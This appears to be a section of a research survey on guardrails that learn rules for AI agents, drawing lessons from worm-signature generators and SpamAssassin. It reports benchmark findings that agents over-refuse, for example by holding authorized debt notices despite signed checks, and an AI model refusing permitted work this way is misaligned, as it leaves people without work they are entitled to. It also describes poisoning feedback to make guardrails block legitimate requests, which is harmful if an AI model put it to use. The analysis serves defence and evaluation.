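When a fifth of the labels were reversed, ReasoningBank lost two thirds of its advantage over the original guardrail and fell slightly below Synapse. A false report stored as a single case distorts only decisions about similar cases, but a broad rule based on it can distort many more. LiSA's threshold prevented most of this damage. Without the threshold, LiSA scored 0.854, and with raw accuracy in place of the Beta quantile, it scored 0.883.

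Counting handles random reversals better than other errors, because independent mistakes tend to contradict correct reports about the same thing. But real mistakes are often shared. If a whole team wrongly believes that sending drawings to a supplier is a leak, all its reports will support the same bad rule. Real users also report late and leave many mistakes unreported. Macro-F1 combines wrong refusals with wrong permissions, so these scores do not show how much less LiSA blocks.

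### Poisoned feedback

Some false reports are deliberate, and this poisoned feedback seems more likely to make a guardrail refuse legitimate work than accept attacks. In Choi and colleagues' main test, a poisoning rate of 20% raised Membrane's false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. In a parallel test of whether poisoning could get harmful requests accepted, attack success rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The damage was limited partly because Membrane rarely retrieved the false entries and its relevance check removed more than a third of those it did retrieve.

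In a harsher test, the false entries bypassed the normal learning process, and false refusals reached 32.1%. Choi and colleagues then gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight, which brought false refusals back to 10.8%. At that weight the software never retrieved the false entries. A correct new entry would probably have had no effect either until somebody vetted it, so this protection makes the guardrail slower to learn.

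Paired harmless examples are a more general remedy because they limit how much a rule can block, whether or not the incident behind it was genuine. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that a rule learned from one incident can block legitimate requests, and that mislabeled harmless cases can cause this without an attacker. They also found that paired examples reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

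### When harm is rare

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A rule blocks 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 90 actions correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 8%.

On a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, the same rule would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 over the million actions is 0.15. The rule makes errors at the same rates in both settings, and only the share of harmful cases differs. If that share is p, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

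precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, f. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, but cutting f to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

A small test cannot confirm such a low rate. To be 95% confident that a rule blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless actions, an operator needs to test it on about 3,000 representative harmless cases and see no false alarms. If the operator has only 100 harmless cases, roughly the number of harmless code traces that Ma and colleagues had, a rule that blocks none of them could still have a false-positive rate of almost 3%.

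Published evaluations mostly don't show this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that detects compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors of their own. One of them scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would still raise 12 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1%, about 250. Precision at the 2% level also ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks, so these near neighbors matter in testing as well as in learning. The detectors only send finished sessions to an analyst, whereas a guardrail with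 the same error rates would interrupt sessions in progress.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict an agent's unethical actions, recalculates precision for a setting where 8% of cases are harmful. No model combined good precision with few misses. The 8% is based on the share of user requests that are malicious, and it is still 800 times the share of harmful actions in the example above.

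Figures from products in use are scarcer. Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real requests from inside the company and found a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The fast first check alone had a rate of 8.5%, and a slower second check cleared most of the actions the first had flagged. At 0.4%, auto mode would wrongly block 4,000 of every million harmless requests.

Anthropic's estimate of the miss rate is much less certain, again because harm is rare. Auto mode missed nine (17%) of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

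OpenAI also has few real dangerous actions to test on. It uses internal traffic to measure how often its automatic reviewer for Codex approves ordinary actions, but it tests safety partly on synthetic cases. According to OpenAI, the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions that reach it, and Codex often finds a safer way to continue after a rejection. The approval rate does not show how many of the rejected actions were dangerous. If dangerous actions are rare, most of the rejected ones may have been harmless.

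### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers first measured over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests or actions, in chatbots. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, contains harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. According to *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), OR-Bench then found over-refusal across 80,000 prompts and 32 models.

Guardrails can score very differently on the two. Choi and colleagues ran several on XSTest and on a difficult subset of OR-Bench.

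| Guardrail | XSTest: harmless refused | XSTest: harmful blocked | OR-Bench-Hard: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 2.8% | 82.0% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 91.0% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B without a memory | 16.0% | 89.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with Membrane's memory | 9.1% | 89.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B retrained on attacks | 52.5% | 99.3% | 94.1% |

WildGuard looks very good on XSTest but close to unusable on OR-Bench-Hard, so a low over-refusal score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a guardrail rarely over-refuses. The last row is the most relevant to guardrails that learn. Choi and colleagues retrained the model's weights on the same kind of paired incidents that Membrane stores as text. Although half of those examples were harmless, the retrained model refused nearly everything on OR-Bench-Hard. Retraining the weights can change how a model responds to requests that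 have little to do with the incident, whereas a memory entry affects only the requests for which the software retrieves it.

Agents need separate tests from chatbots because an agent that refuses can leave the user stranded, whereas a chatbot that refuses just withholds the harmful text. For this reason, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) rejects the assumption that refusing is safe. Agent tests also need closely matched cases. AgentHarm has harmless counterparts for its harmful tasks, but *AgentBoundary* (2026) sets a stricter standard by keeping the tools, situation and action the same and changing only the facts that determine whether the action is allowed.

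*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) counts an agent as over-refusing if it unnecessarily refuses a permitted task or adds restrictions that seriously impair the task. Among 13 models, over-refusal rates ranged from 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. The same two models had the lowest and highest rates of unsafe actions, at 2% and 58%. In this test, models that over-refused more mostly also took more unsafe actions, so over-refusal is not simply a result of making models safer. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with 4% unsafe actions but 17% over-refusal.

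*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) is the test closest to a guardrail's job. Each of its 106 written scenarios describes a proposed action and the available evidence, and a model must either let the action proceed or hold it for review. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorized actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

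Some scenarios imitate well-known scandals. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the action. In its counterpart, the agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and due process, but 24 of the 30 combinations still held it. Overall, accuracy was 98.5% on the scenarios based on real incidents and 63.8% on the counterparts.

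The size of these gaps is uncertain. Three independent raters disagreed with some of the labels. Under their majority verdict, the gap between incidents and counterparts shrinks to about four points, but the overall rate of wrongly held actions rises to 41.1%. The scenarios in which the action should proceed may also be harder, and the models only read a description of a decision and did no work themselves.

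The instructions may also have caused some of the over-refusal. Serdar and Mertayak told every model to ask a person when an action is materially risky, and listed external, sensitive and costly actions among the examples. They did not tell the models that signed evidence can clear an external action, and they did not test other wordings. A debt notice is external and sensitive however many checks it has passed, so a model that applied the rule literally would hold the notice.

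## What happened when intrusion detectors wrote their own signatures?

Network security researchers ran into the problem of overgeneralized rules two decades ago, when they built software that wrote rules against computer worms. An intrusion detector is a program that watches network traffic for attacks. Many detectors rely on signatures, which are patterns that describe known attacks. A worm's signature might be a port number, which identifies the service under attack, and a string of bytes from the worm's code. The detector raises an alarm when traffic to that port contains the string. A detector that sits in the path of the traffic can also block the matching traffic.

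People wrote almost all of these signatures by hand, and many were too broad. Snort, a widely used open-source detector, raised an alarm by default at the characters "../", which attackers put into web addresses to reach private files. Bolzoni and Etalle, in *APHRODITE*, point out that these characters are also common in legitimate traffic. They cite one organization that collected over 15,000 alerts per sensor per day, and an estimate that up to 99% of alarms can be false. Agarwal and Hussain (2018), in *Identification of Flaws in the Design of Signatures for Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that database attacks often contain the operator "or", and that a carelessly written pattern for it also flags "projector" and "actor".

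### Worms that outran the analysts

In 2001, the Code Red worm took over 14 hours to infect the computers vulnerable to it. About 18 months later, Slammer took less than ten minutes. An analyst needed hours or days to write a signature, which meant isolating a copy of the worm, finding bytes that stayed the same in every copy, and checking that other traffic did not contain them. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) cites simulations in which a signature ready within an hour could contain a worm like Code Red, but one like Slammer might allow only 60 seconds.

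A network operator could apply a cruder rule sooner by blocking the port a worm was using, but Kim and Karp (2004) note in *Autograph* that blocking port 80 everywhere would shut down the web. Researchers wanted software that could find a narrow rule as quickly as an operator could impose a broad one.

### Where the suspicious traffic came from

*Honeycomb* (Kreibich and Crowcroft, 2003) generated signatures from traffic to honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. Anything that contacts a honeypot is suspicious, so nobody has to label the traffic. It compared each incoming message with earlier messages to the same port and turned the longest string they shared into a signature. In 24 hours on an unprotected home connection, it produced 25 signatures containing byte strings, with an average length of 136 bytes. They included precise signatures for Slammer, based on six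 attacks, and for Code Red II, based on three.

Kreibich and Crowcroft reported no false-alarm rate, and they could not have measured one with their honeypots, which received no legitimate traffic. Some harmless protocols also contain long fixed strings, and Honeycomb could have mistaken these for attacks. Kreibich and Crowcroft suggested giving it a list of strings known to be harmless.

EarlyBird, which Singh and colleagues built, learned from all the traffic of about 5,000 computers at the University of California, San Diego. It relied on the observation that the same string rarely travels from many senders to many receivers unless a worm is spreading. EarlyBird looked for 40-byte strings that recurred at least three times within a minute, then counted the different computers that sent and received each one. It made a string a signature when the count reached 30 senders and 30 receivers.

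The threshold of 30 was a compromise between finding worms quickly and avoiding false alarms. With a threshold of two senders and two receivers, EarlyBird found Slammer within a second, but after ten minutes it had over 1,000 candidate signatures. With a threshold of 30, it took up to five seconds to find Slammer and had only five or six candidates. Two of those were worms, and the other three or four were harmless strings. A whitelist, a list of strings that must never become signatures, removed the harmless ones.

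Over eight months, EarlyBird detected every worm outbreak reported on public security mailing lists. Singh and colleagues describe its false alarms as relatively few but give no rate. Over 99% of the false alarms came from standard headers in email and web traffic, in more than 2,000 variations. A program that understood the header format could whitelist these automatically. Popular files on the file-sharing network BitTorrent were harder to exclude because, like worms, they travel from many computers to many others.

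These eight months provide much more evidence about detection than about blocking. EarlyBird reported its signatures to people, and Singh and colleagues let it block traffic only on a small scale in a laboratory. For wider use, they suggested slowing traffic that matched a doubtful signature and blocking it only if the string continued to spread. A mistaken signature would then cause temporary delays instead of an outage.

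Kim and Karp's system, Autograph, learned only from computers that scanned the network as a worm would. If an outside computer tried to reach several internal addresses where nothing answered, Autograph treated its later successful connections as suspicious. It cut the contents of these connections into blocks and chose the block that appeared in the most connections as a signature. It then set aside the connections containing that block and repeated the process until its signatures covered a chosen share of the suspicious traffic.

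In a day of web traffic from a research laboratory, about 5% of the suspicious connections were harmless. When Autograph had to cover between 90% and 94.8% of the suspicious connections, its signatures caught every worm connection and raised no false alarms. When it had to cover more, it began to write signatures for the harmless ones, mostly from standard text at the end of web requests. Kim and Karp tested the signatures on the same traffic Autograph had learned from, and they expected the safe range to differ elsewhere.

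Some of Autograph's apparent false alarms were real attacks. Kim and Karp had used a detector's existing hand-written signatures to decide which connections were worms, and those signatures had missed several Nimda-infected computers that Autograph caught. Similarly, when software tests a new safety rule against the decisions of old ones, it will count a correct refusal as a mistake if the old rules allowed the request.

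Kim and Karp thought human review of each new signature would be too slow during a worm outbreak. They proposed that an administrator review Autograph's signatures during a training period and ban any that matched ordinary traffic. Autograph would then run without human review, with the list of banned strings as its main protection against false alarms.

Sharing information between sites made Autograph faster. In a simulated outbreak, a typical monitor working alone needed two and a half hours to collect five copies of the worm, which had by then infected over a quarter of the vulnerable computers. When 63 monitors shared which computers were scanning, the fastest had five copies after about 25 minutes. But a signature sent from that monitor to every site will block traffic on networks whose harmless traffic Autograph has never seen.

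### Worms that change their bytes

Honeycomb, EarlyBird and Autograph all looked for a single long string that every copy of a worm contained. A polymorphic worm encrypts or rewrites its code each time it spreads, so its copies may have no long string in common. In 2005, *Polygraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, showed that such worms can still have a signature, because a worm usually has to send particular bytes to reach the faulty part of a server's program. Newsome and colleagues examined more than 15 software flaws and found that nearly all of them required some fixed bytes.

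One attack on the Apache web server, for example, must contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", two "Host:" headers and a few bytes of a memory address. The headers are part of ordinary web requests, and the piece of the address is so short that Newsome and colleagues found such bytes in harmless traffic too. No single string is enough to identify the attack, but a request that contains all of them is much more likely to be one.

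Polygraph could learn three kinds of signature from one pool of suspicious traffic and one of harmless traffic. A conjunction requires several strings in any order, while a token subsequence requires them in a particular order. A Bayes signature gives each string a score and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

A signature made of several short strings can match by chance more often than one made of a single longer string. Newsome and colleagues compared the string "two" with the letters o, n, e and z in that order, with anything in between. In 1,000 random bytes, the four letters appear in order 55% of the time. "Two" can start at 998 positions, each with a chance of one in 16.8 million, so it appears in about six of every 100,000 such samples. Polygraph therefore subtracts points for each gap when it looks for a token subsequence.

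Newsome and colleagues tested Polygraph on polymorphic worms they had made from real attacks, and reported low rates of false alarms and misses. Their experiments used recorded traffic, whereas EarlyBird was deployed.

### How the harmless pool shapes a signature

An invented example shows why the pool of harmless traffic matters so much. Suppose a worm attacks a company's web server through the page where customers open their invoices. The software has captured five of the worm's requests, which all share four features. It then counts how often each feature occurs in two pools of 1,000 harmless requests, one from a weekday and one from a weekend when no customer opened an invoice.

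| Feature | Suspicious requests (of 5) | Weekday pool (of 1,000) | Weekend pool (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HTTP/1.1" | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "/invoice" | 5 | 120 | 0 |
| Two "Host:" headers | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Three-byte memory address | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The software discards any feature that occurs in more than 5% of the harmless requests. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining features that no harmless request in the pool contains in full. A smaller set is better because a variant of the worm can escape by lacking any one feature in the set. If several sets are equally small, the software prefers longer strings, which are less likely to occur by chance.

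With the weekday pool, the software discards "HTTP/1.1" and "/invoice". The memory address alone would block four harmless requests, and the double header alone would block six. If no harmless request contains both, the software requires both, and the signature describes something the attack needs.

With the weekend pool, the software discards only "HTTP/1.1". Each of the other three features matches nothing in the pool, so one is enough for a signature, and the software picks "/invoice" because it is the longest string. The signature produces no false positives on 1,000 harmless requests. On Monday morning it blocks 12% of the server's legitimate requests, including every customer request to open an invoice.

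The problem was that the weekend pool contained no harmless requests resembling the attack, and even a million more weekend requests would not have added any. The suspicious traffic and the algorithm were fine. The weekday signature may not be safe either, since 1,000 requests is a small test.

A Bayes signature uses the same counts to give each string a graded score. If a string occurs in a share t of the suspicious requests and a share s of the harmless ones, its score is log(t/s). In base 2, the weekday pool gives "HTTP/1.1" a score of 0, "/invoice" about 3, and the memory address about 8. Polygraph sets the alarm threshold to keep false alarms in the harmless pool below a limit the operator chooses. The limit therefore holds only for traffic that resembles the pool.

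Mistakes in the suspicious pool can do as much damage. If one of the five captured requests had been an ordinary visit to the home page, "HTTP/1.1" might have been the only feature common to all five, and a conjunction built from it would block everything. Polygraph can handle such noise by writing several signatures that each cover part of the pool, but this takes more computation. Hamsa, a 2006 system, was designed to handle noise faster. Its signatures are conjunctions that can also require a string to occur several times, like the double header in the example. It processed 500 suspicious samples, a fifth of them noise, together with 100 megabytes of normal traffic in under six seconds. Its developers reported that it was also more accurate than Polygraph.

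### What an attacker can force

Also in 2006, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok showed that attackers could mislead signature generators into blocking legitimate traffic. Two years later, Shobha Venkataraman, Avrim Blum and Dawn Song proved that an attacker can force any program that learns signatures by extracting patterns to make at least a certain number of mistakes.

Suppose that one string identifies a worm, and the attacker has surrounded it with decoys so that the learner has r equally plausible candidates. The attacker sends a request that contains half of them. The learner can't tell whether the true string is in that half, which would make the request a worm. An attacker who can predict the learner's answers can choose the true string in advance so that every answer is wrong. Each mistake eliminates only half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at least log₂ r mistakes,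 or ten with 1,024 candidates. If the signature requires all of n strings, each with its own r candidates, the minimum is n × log₂ r, or 30 for three strings.

A learner that must never raise a false alarm does far worse. Its signature has to require all 1,024 strings, since any of them might be the true one. The attacker can then leave a different decoy out of each new copy of the worm. Each copy evades detection and eliminates only one candidate, so the learner can miss 1,023 copies before it finds the true string.

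The proof assumes that the attacker can plant convincing decoys and that the learner relies on features the attacker controls. A good pool of harmless traffic helps the learner by ruling out decoys that are common in ordinary use. If that leaves only four candidates, the attacker can force just two mistakes. The limit does not apply to a generator that analyses the vulnerable program to find which inputs trigger the flaw, because the attacker cannot change what the flaw requires. The limit also describes the worst case, so it does not predict how many mistakes a learner will make when nobody is trying to deceive it.

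### From network bytes to agents' actions

Language models can now draft signatures for Snort and for Suricata, a similar detector, and rules in Sigma, a common format for log searches. A model can work from a written description of an attack instead of comparing several captured copies. It may also identify "/invoice" as probably an ordinary web page. But it has no data on how often customers open invoices on a particular server, so its drafts need to be tested against local traffic, as Polygraph's signatures do.

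HARD's gate writer, which drafts text patterns from attacks on AI agents, closely resembles these signature generators. A conjunction like Polygraph's matches when all its terms are present, wherever they occur, so it would have caught the malicious package that the gate writer's single-line pattern missed. It would probably have blocked more harmless packages too.

For AI monitors, the most useful lesson from the worm years is that people should choose harmless examples as carefully as incidents. The examples should come from the place where the rule will apply and cover everything that routinely happens there, including work done only on weekdays or at the end of the month. A company that receives a rule from another company should test it on its own logs first. EarlyBird's whitelist also suggests that recurring false alarms may have a few common causes, so people can remove them in groups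 after watching a monitor for some months.

The need for speed applies less to rules for coding agents. Kim and Karp gave up human review of each signature because a worm could infect most of its victims within minutes. A coding agent that leaks a key does serious damage, but the leak does not usually spread to thousands of other companies within hours. An operator can often revoke the key, pause the agent and spend an afternoon reviewing the new rule. Attacks that spread automatically from one agent to another would be an exception.

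The analogy between intrusion signatures and safety rules for agents is weakest in what a rule has to recognize. A network protocol has a fixed syntax, and every attack on a given software flaw has to contain certain bytes. Harmful actions by an agent have no such fixed part. An agent can delete a folder with a shell command, a Python function or a request to a storage service, and a rule that recognizes one of these may miss the others. Whether an agent's action is harmful can also depend on who asked for it and why, whereas a packet from the Slammer worm is an attack no matter who sends it.

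Intrusion detectors sometimes need context too, and Bolzoni and Etalle's system gets some from the server's response. It passes on an alert mainly when the response also looks unusual, for example when a web page suddenly returns a database table. On a standard benchmark, this reduced Snort's false alarms on web traffic from 599 packets to five without missing any additional attacks. A monitor that reviews an agent's finished actions could use the same method, but a guardrail can't, because it has to decide before the action runs, when there is no response to examine.

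## How do spam filters test, release and correct their rules?

Most of the worm-signature generators were research projects, but spam filter developers have released rules to the public for more than two decades and have had to repair the damage from bad ones. Apache SpamAssassin, a free filter maintained by volunteers, is unusually well documented because its tests, code and bug reports are public. People write most of its rules, and software tests them, sets how much each one counts and releases them. For some years, software also wrote rules directly from spam.

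### Points instead of verdicts

SpamAssassin adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message, so a single rule does not normally block a message by itself. Each rule looks for one feature, such as a phrase in the text or a sending server on a blocklist. Rules that look for signs of legitimate mail subtract points. When the total reaches 5.0, the default threshold, SpamAssassin labels the message as spam, and the mail system typically moves it to a junk folder.

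Suppose a small supplier emails an invoice on December 31, 2009. The scores below are invented, except for the first.

| Feature of the message | Points |
|---|---|
| The sending server is on the SpamCop blocklist | 1.5 |
| The subject line is in capital letters | 0.8 |
| The recipient has received legitimate mail from this address | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The invoice scores well below 5.0, so it reaches the inbox even though the blocklist is wrong about the supplier. Justin Mason, one of SpamAssassin's developers, described a real case in which SpamCop had listed Gmail and Yahoo Groups for much of six weeks. The blocklist matched 23% of Mason's legitimate mail in one month, but he lost none of it, because the rule was worth only 1.5 points and other rules outweighed it. Administrators who rejected all mail from listed senders were losing legitimate mail.

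### Testing rules on volunteers' mail

A new rule starts in a developer's "sandbox", where it can be tested without affecting users' mail. Each night, volunteers run the current rules over their own sorted mail. They can upload only the resulting logs, so nobody else has to see the messages, as Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* says the collection used to set scores held about a million messages from around 15 people, and calls the arrangement largely a trust system.

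Apache SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* sets strict rules for how the volunteers label mail. Recipients must sort their own mail by hand, because nobody else knows which newsletters they signed up for. Spam reports from an internet provider's customers are not acceptable, since some people press "report as spam" instead of unsubscribing. The legitimate mail must also be a representative mix, and a collection made up only of past false alarms counts as bad data. LiSA, by contrast, learns the limits of its rules mostly from reports of its own mistakes.

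To judge a rule, the developers calculate its S/O ratio. If the rule matches s percent of spam and h percent of legitimate mail, the ratio is s / (s + h). A rule that matches 8.77% of spam and 0.21% of legitimate mail has a ratio of 0.977. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* sets three conditions for promoting a rule to the set that users receive: a ratio of at least 0.95, matches in more than 0.25% of spam, and matches in less than 1% of legitimate mail. The plan describes these figures as approximate, and Apache SpamAssassin later marked it as out of date. In 2006, the code already required matches in only 0.02% of spam.

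The S/O ratio equals precision only if half of all mail is spam. If only a tenth is spam, about a third of the messages matched by a rule with a ratio of 0.95 would be legitimate. That would be unacceptable for a rule that blocks mail, but may be fine for one that adds a point to a message's spam score.

Apache SpamAssassin's promotion script also requires a rule to qualify on three separate days, based on results from at least three sources. It exempts rules too new to have three days of results, so that developers can respond quickly to an outbreak. Developers can skip the accuracy test by tagging a rule for publication. Nobody has to vote on a promotion beforehand, because the project lets developers make changes first and review them afterwards.

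A promoted rule drops out of the active set when it no longer meets the criteria, which can happen as spammers change their wording. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* exempts the core rules from this, so somebody has to delete those by hand.

### Fitting the scores

A separate program sets the number of points each rule is worth by searching for the combination of scores that produces the fewest false alarms and misses on the volunteers' mail. At different times, the project has used a simple neural network and a genetic algorithm for this search. The genetic algorithm makes many variations of a list of scores, keeps those with the fewest errors and varies them again.

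The program fits all the scores together, so a rule's score does not show how good that rule is on its own. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* gives the example of two rules based on the estimated probability that a message is spam. The rule for around 80% can get more points than the rule for 99%, because messages in the 99% group usually match many other rules too and need fewer points from this one.

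Changing one score can therefore make others wrong. Apache SpamAssassin's *High-level how* describes automatic updates that keep the scores of established rules fixed and calculate scores only for new rules, taking the fixed scores into account. One unusual night of mail can then distort only the new rules' scores.

### Numbered updates

Once the rules and scores are ready, software checks that the whole set loads without errors and abandons the update if not. Otherwise, it packs the rules into a signed archive and publishes a version number in the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Each installation downloads the archive if the published number is higher than its own. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes this as a nightly job.

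An Apache SpamAssassin installation ignores any rule update numbered lower than the one it already has, so developers cannot withdraw a bad update by announcing the previous number. The project's *Disable sa-update auto updates publication* describes an emergency script that copies an earlier, reliable rule set and releases it under a new, higher number. Developers can also stop publishing updates while the software continues to build packages.

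Apache SpamAssassin calculates new scores only when it has at least 100,000 legitimate messages and 60,000 spam messages. In 2023, the supply of fresh spam fell to 5,105 messages, and users received no updates for more than two weeks. In response to a complaint, a developer said the system was operating as designed (Apache SpamAssassin, *For more than 15 days I've been getting "no fresh updates"*, 2023).

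This precaution can also delay corrections. In April 2026, a run stopped because it had only 66,682 legitimate messages. Hardin pointed out in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* that the failure held back every rule update, including fixes for known bugs. Hardin proposed reusing the previous scores when there is too little mail to generate new ones, so that corrections could still go out. A guardrail that requires a lot of evidence before any rule change would have the same problem, and would need a separate way to remove bad rules.

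### Rules written from spam

Mason was experimenting with automatically generated rules in 2006, and in March 2007 published a new method for extracting them from recent spam. The resulting rules became known as the "sought" rules. Mason (2007) explains that the program splits each spam message into phrases of two or three words and counts how many messages contain each phrase. It then deletes every phrase that occurs in any legitimate message. Finally, it extends each remaining phrase in both directions, one character at a time, as long as the longer version still matches the same spam messages.

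An early trial on 1,816 spam messages advertising cheap software shows why removing candidate phrases found in known legitimate mail was not enough. The remaining candidates included "XP Pro" and "Photoshop CS", each of which appeared in about 76% of the spam and none of the 7,481 legitimate messages. Either phrase could appear in an ordinary email from a designer or a computer shop, but the legitimate collection evidently contained no such emails. Mason wrote that a way to discard poor patterns was probably the biggest item on the wish list.

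*Rule Discovery Progress Update* (Mason, 2007) describes several protections that Mason had added by August. The program now compared about 3,500 recent spam messages with text from over 50,000 legitimate ones. A phrase had to be at least 30 characters long, which excluded short product names, and occur in at least 1% of the spam. Mason then read the resulting rules, 28 of them on one day, before submitting them for testing. Mason had removed only a couple of rules at this step, because they contained the addresses of spamtraps (mailboxes set up only to attract spam), not because of false alarms.

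In tests on the mail of Mason and three other developers, the rules matched nearly 70,000 messages, of which two were legitimate. They caught between 3% and 33% of the spam, depending on the collection. These are good results for rules written by software. Much of the mail came from people whose messages Mason had not used to generate the rules. Looking for long phrases reduces false matches but does not rule them out. One rule looked for "Home Networking For Dummies 3rd Edition $10", which a bookshop might also write.

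Mason also wanted a higher standard for machine-written rules. A hand-written rule could qualify if it matched no more than 1% of legitimate mail, but *"promothreshold" parameter to set rule-promotion metadata* (Mason, 2006) proposed a limit of zero for automatically generated rules. When the "sought" rules were ready for users, Mason released them through a separate signed channel that administrators had to choose, and asked for copies of any false positives. Apache SpamAssassin's settings kept the "sought" rules out of the main rule set.

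The project later updated the sought rules every four hours, which probably left little time for anyone to read each batch. Rules copied from old spam quickly lose their value, and Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset* now warns people not to use the sought rules because nobody maintains them anymore.

### The date rule of January 2010

On January 1, 2010, SpamAssassin began treating ordinary mail as suspicious because of its date. A volunteer had contributed a rule to catch spam dated far in the future. The rule matched any year from 2010 to 2099 and had no expiry date.

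Tests on old mail could hardly have revealed the problem. Apache SpamAssassin's copy of the contributed file lists test counts from December 2006 for neighboring rules, based on 36,802 spam messages and 9,829 legitimate ones. Legitimate mail from 2006 is not dated 2010 unless the sender's clock is wrong. The date rule would therefore have looked almost perfect in such a test, which is presumably why the fitting program gave it a high score, between 2.1 and 3.6 points depending on whether an installation used network lookups and statistical learning.

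Suppose the supplier sends the same invoice again on New Year's Day. If the filter uses network lookups but not statistical learning, the date rule adds 3.384 points, the total rises from 1.8 to 5.18, and the invoice goes to the junk folder. If the filter uses both, the rule adds 3.188 points. Assuming that the other scores stay the same, the total is then 4.99 and the invoice is delivered.

Most legitimate mail scores so low that it could receive the extra points without being marked as spam. Mason's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010) put the false-positive rate at 2% for the first 13 hours of 2010.

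Someone had warned the developers 14 months ahead, in Apache SpamAssassin's *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, and had urged them to act early because many people never update the rules that come with their operating system. In mid-2009, Mason corrected the rule by changing one digit so that it would start at 2020. But Mason changed only the development version and forgot to copy the correction to version 3.2, which people were using, and nobody else noticed. The update channel for 3.2 had not changed since at least August.

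The developers released the fix on New Year's Day, at around 19:00 UTC according to *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010), but it did not solve the problem everywhere at once. In *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (Apache SpamAssassin, 2010), some administrators reported still having the old rule after running the update. A developer warned that a separately distributed rule collection contained another copy of it. One administrator had the corrected file by January 9, but mail kept receiving the extra 3.188 points until the administrator restarted the right program. Another edited the file by hand to keep mail moving, and a developer complained that this had destroyed the evidence of what went wrong.

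The date rule was a failure of expiry and release. A person wrote the rule, so the case is no evidence that software is bad at rule induction. Software made the failure worse by giving a simple rule such a high score, and Mason suggested preventing this unless a person had vetted and trusted the rule. The rule was also unnecessary, because SpamAssassin already had one that compared a message's date with the current time, a check that does not go out of date.

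Machine-written safety rules can become outdated in the same way. A rule that allows downloads from one approved server becomes wrong when the company switches servers, and replaying last year's logs will not reveal the error. Developers can test for some of these failures by changing the dates, server names or software versions in old cases before replaying them.

### Rejecting harmful training examples

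SpamAssassin's volunteers check the mail used to test its rules, but some filters learn from whatever mail their users receive. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) showed that an attacker who supplies a small share of a filter's training mail can make the filter unusable.

A defense called "reject on negative impact" trains the filter with and without a new message and compares the two versions on mail whose labels are already trusted. If adding the message causes too many extra errors, the defense leaves it out of training. In tests, this worked against messages filled with a dictionary's worth of ordinary words, which teach a filter to treat normal vocabulary as a sign of spam. It failed against an attack designed to block one particular message the victim was expecting, because the trusted mail contained nothing similar enough to that message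 to reveal the damage.

The same test could protect a guardrail from poisoned feedback. Software would draft rules with and without a reported incident, then compare them on trusted cases. A planted report that made the guardrail block all package installations would fail if those cases included an installation. A report aimed at one team's unusual deployment script would probably pass, because the trusted cases are unlikely to include that script. The test may also reject an honest report, such as one about a real leak that looks so much like routine work that any rule drafted from it causes false alarms. A person should therefore review the rejected reports.

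### Why mistakes about spam are easier to repair

Large mail providers also release bad filters. For several days in late April 2025, Microsoft's Exchange Online sent legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to junk folders. Microsoft traced the problem to a machine-learning model that had misclassified them as spam, and restored the previous version. SpamAssassin's corrections are usually smaller, such as a May edit in its change log that stopped one rule from matching invitations to Slack, a workplace chat service (Apache SpamAssassin, 2025).

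In cases like these, the message usually still exists, and the recipient can move it from the junk folder to the inbox and report the error. This is not always enough, since a job offer found two weeks late may be worthless, and mail that a server deletes or rejects never reaches the junk folder. But most false alarms waste only a little time, and a missed spam message wastes even less. Developers can therefore test a doubtful rule for three days before releasing it, and let some spam through in the meantime.

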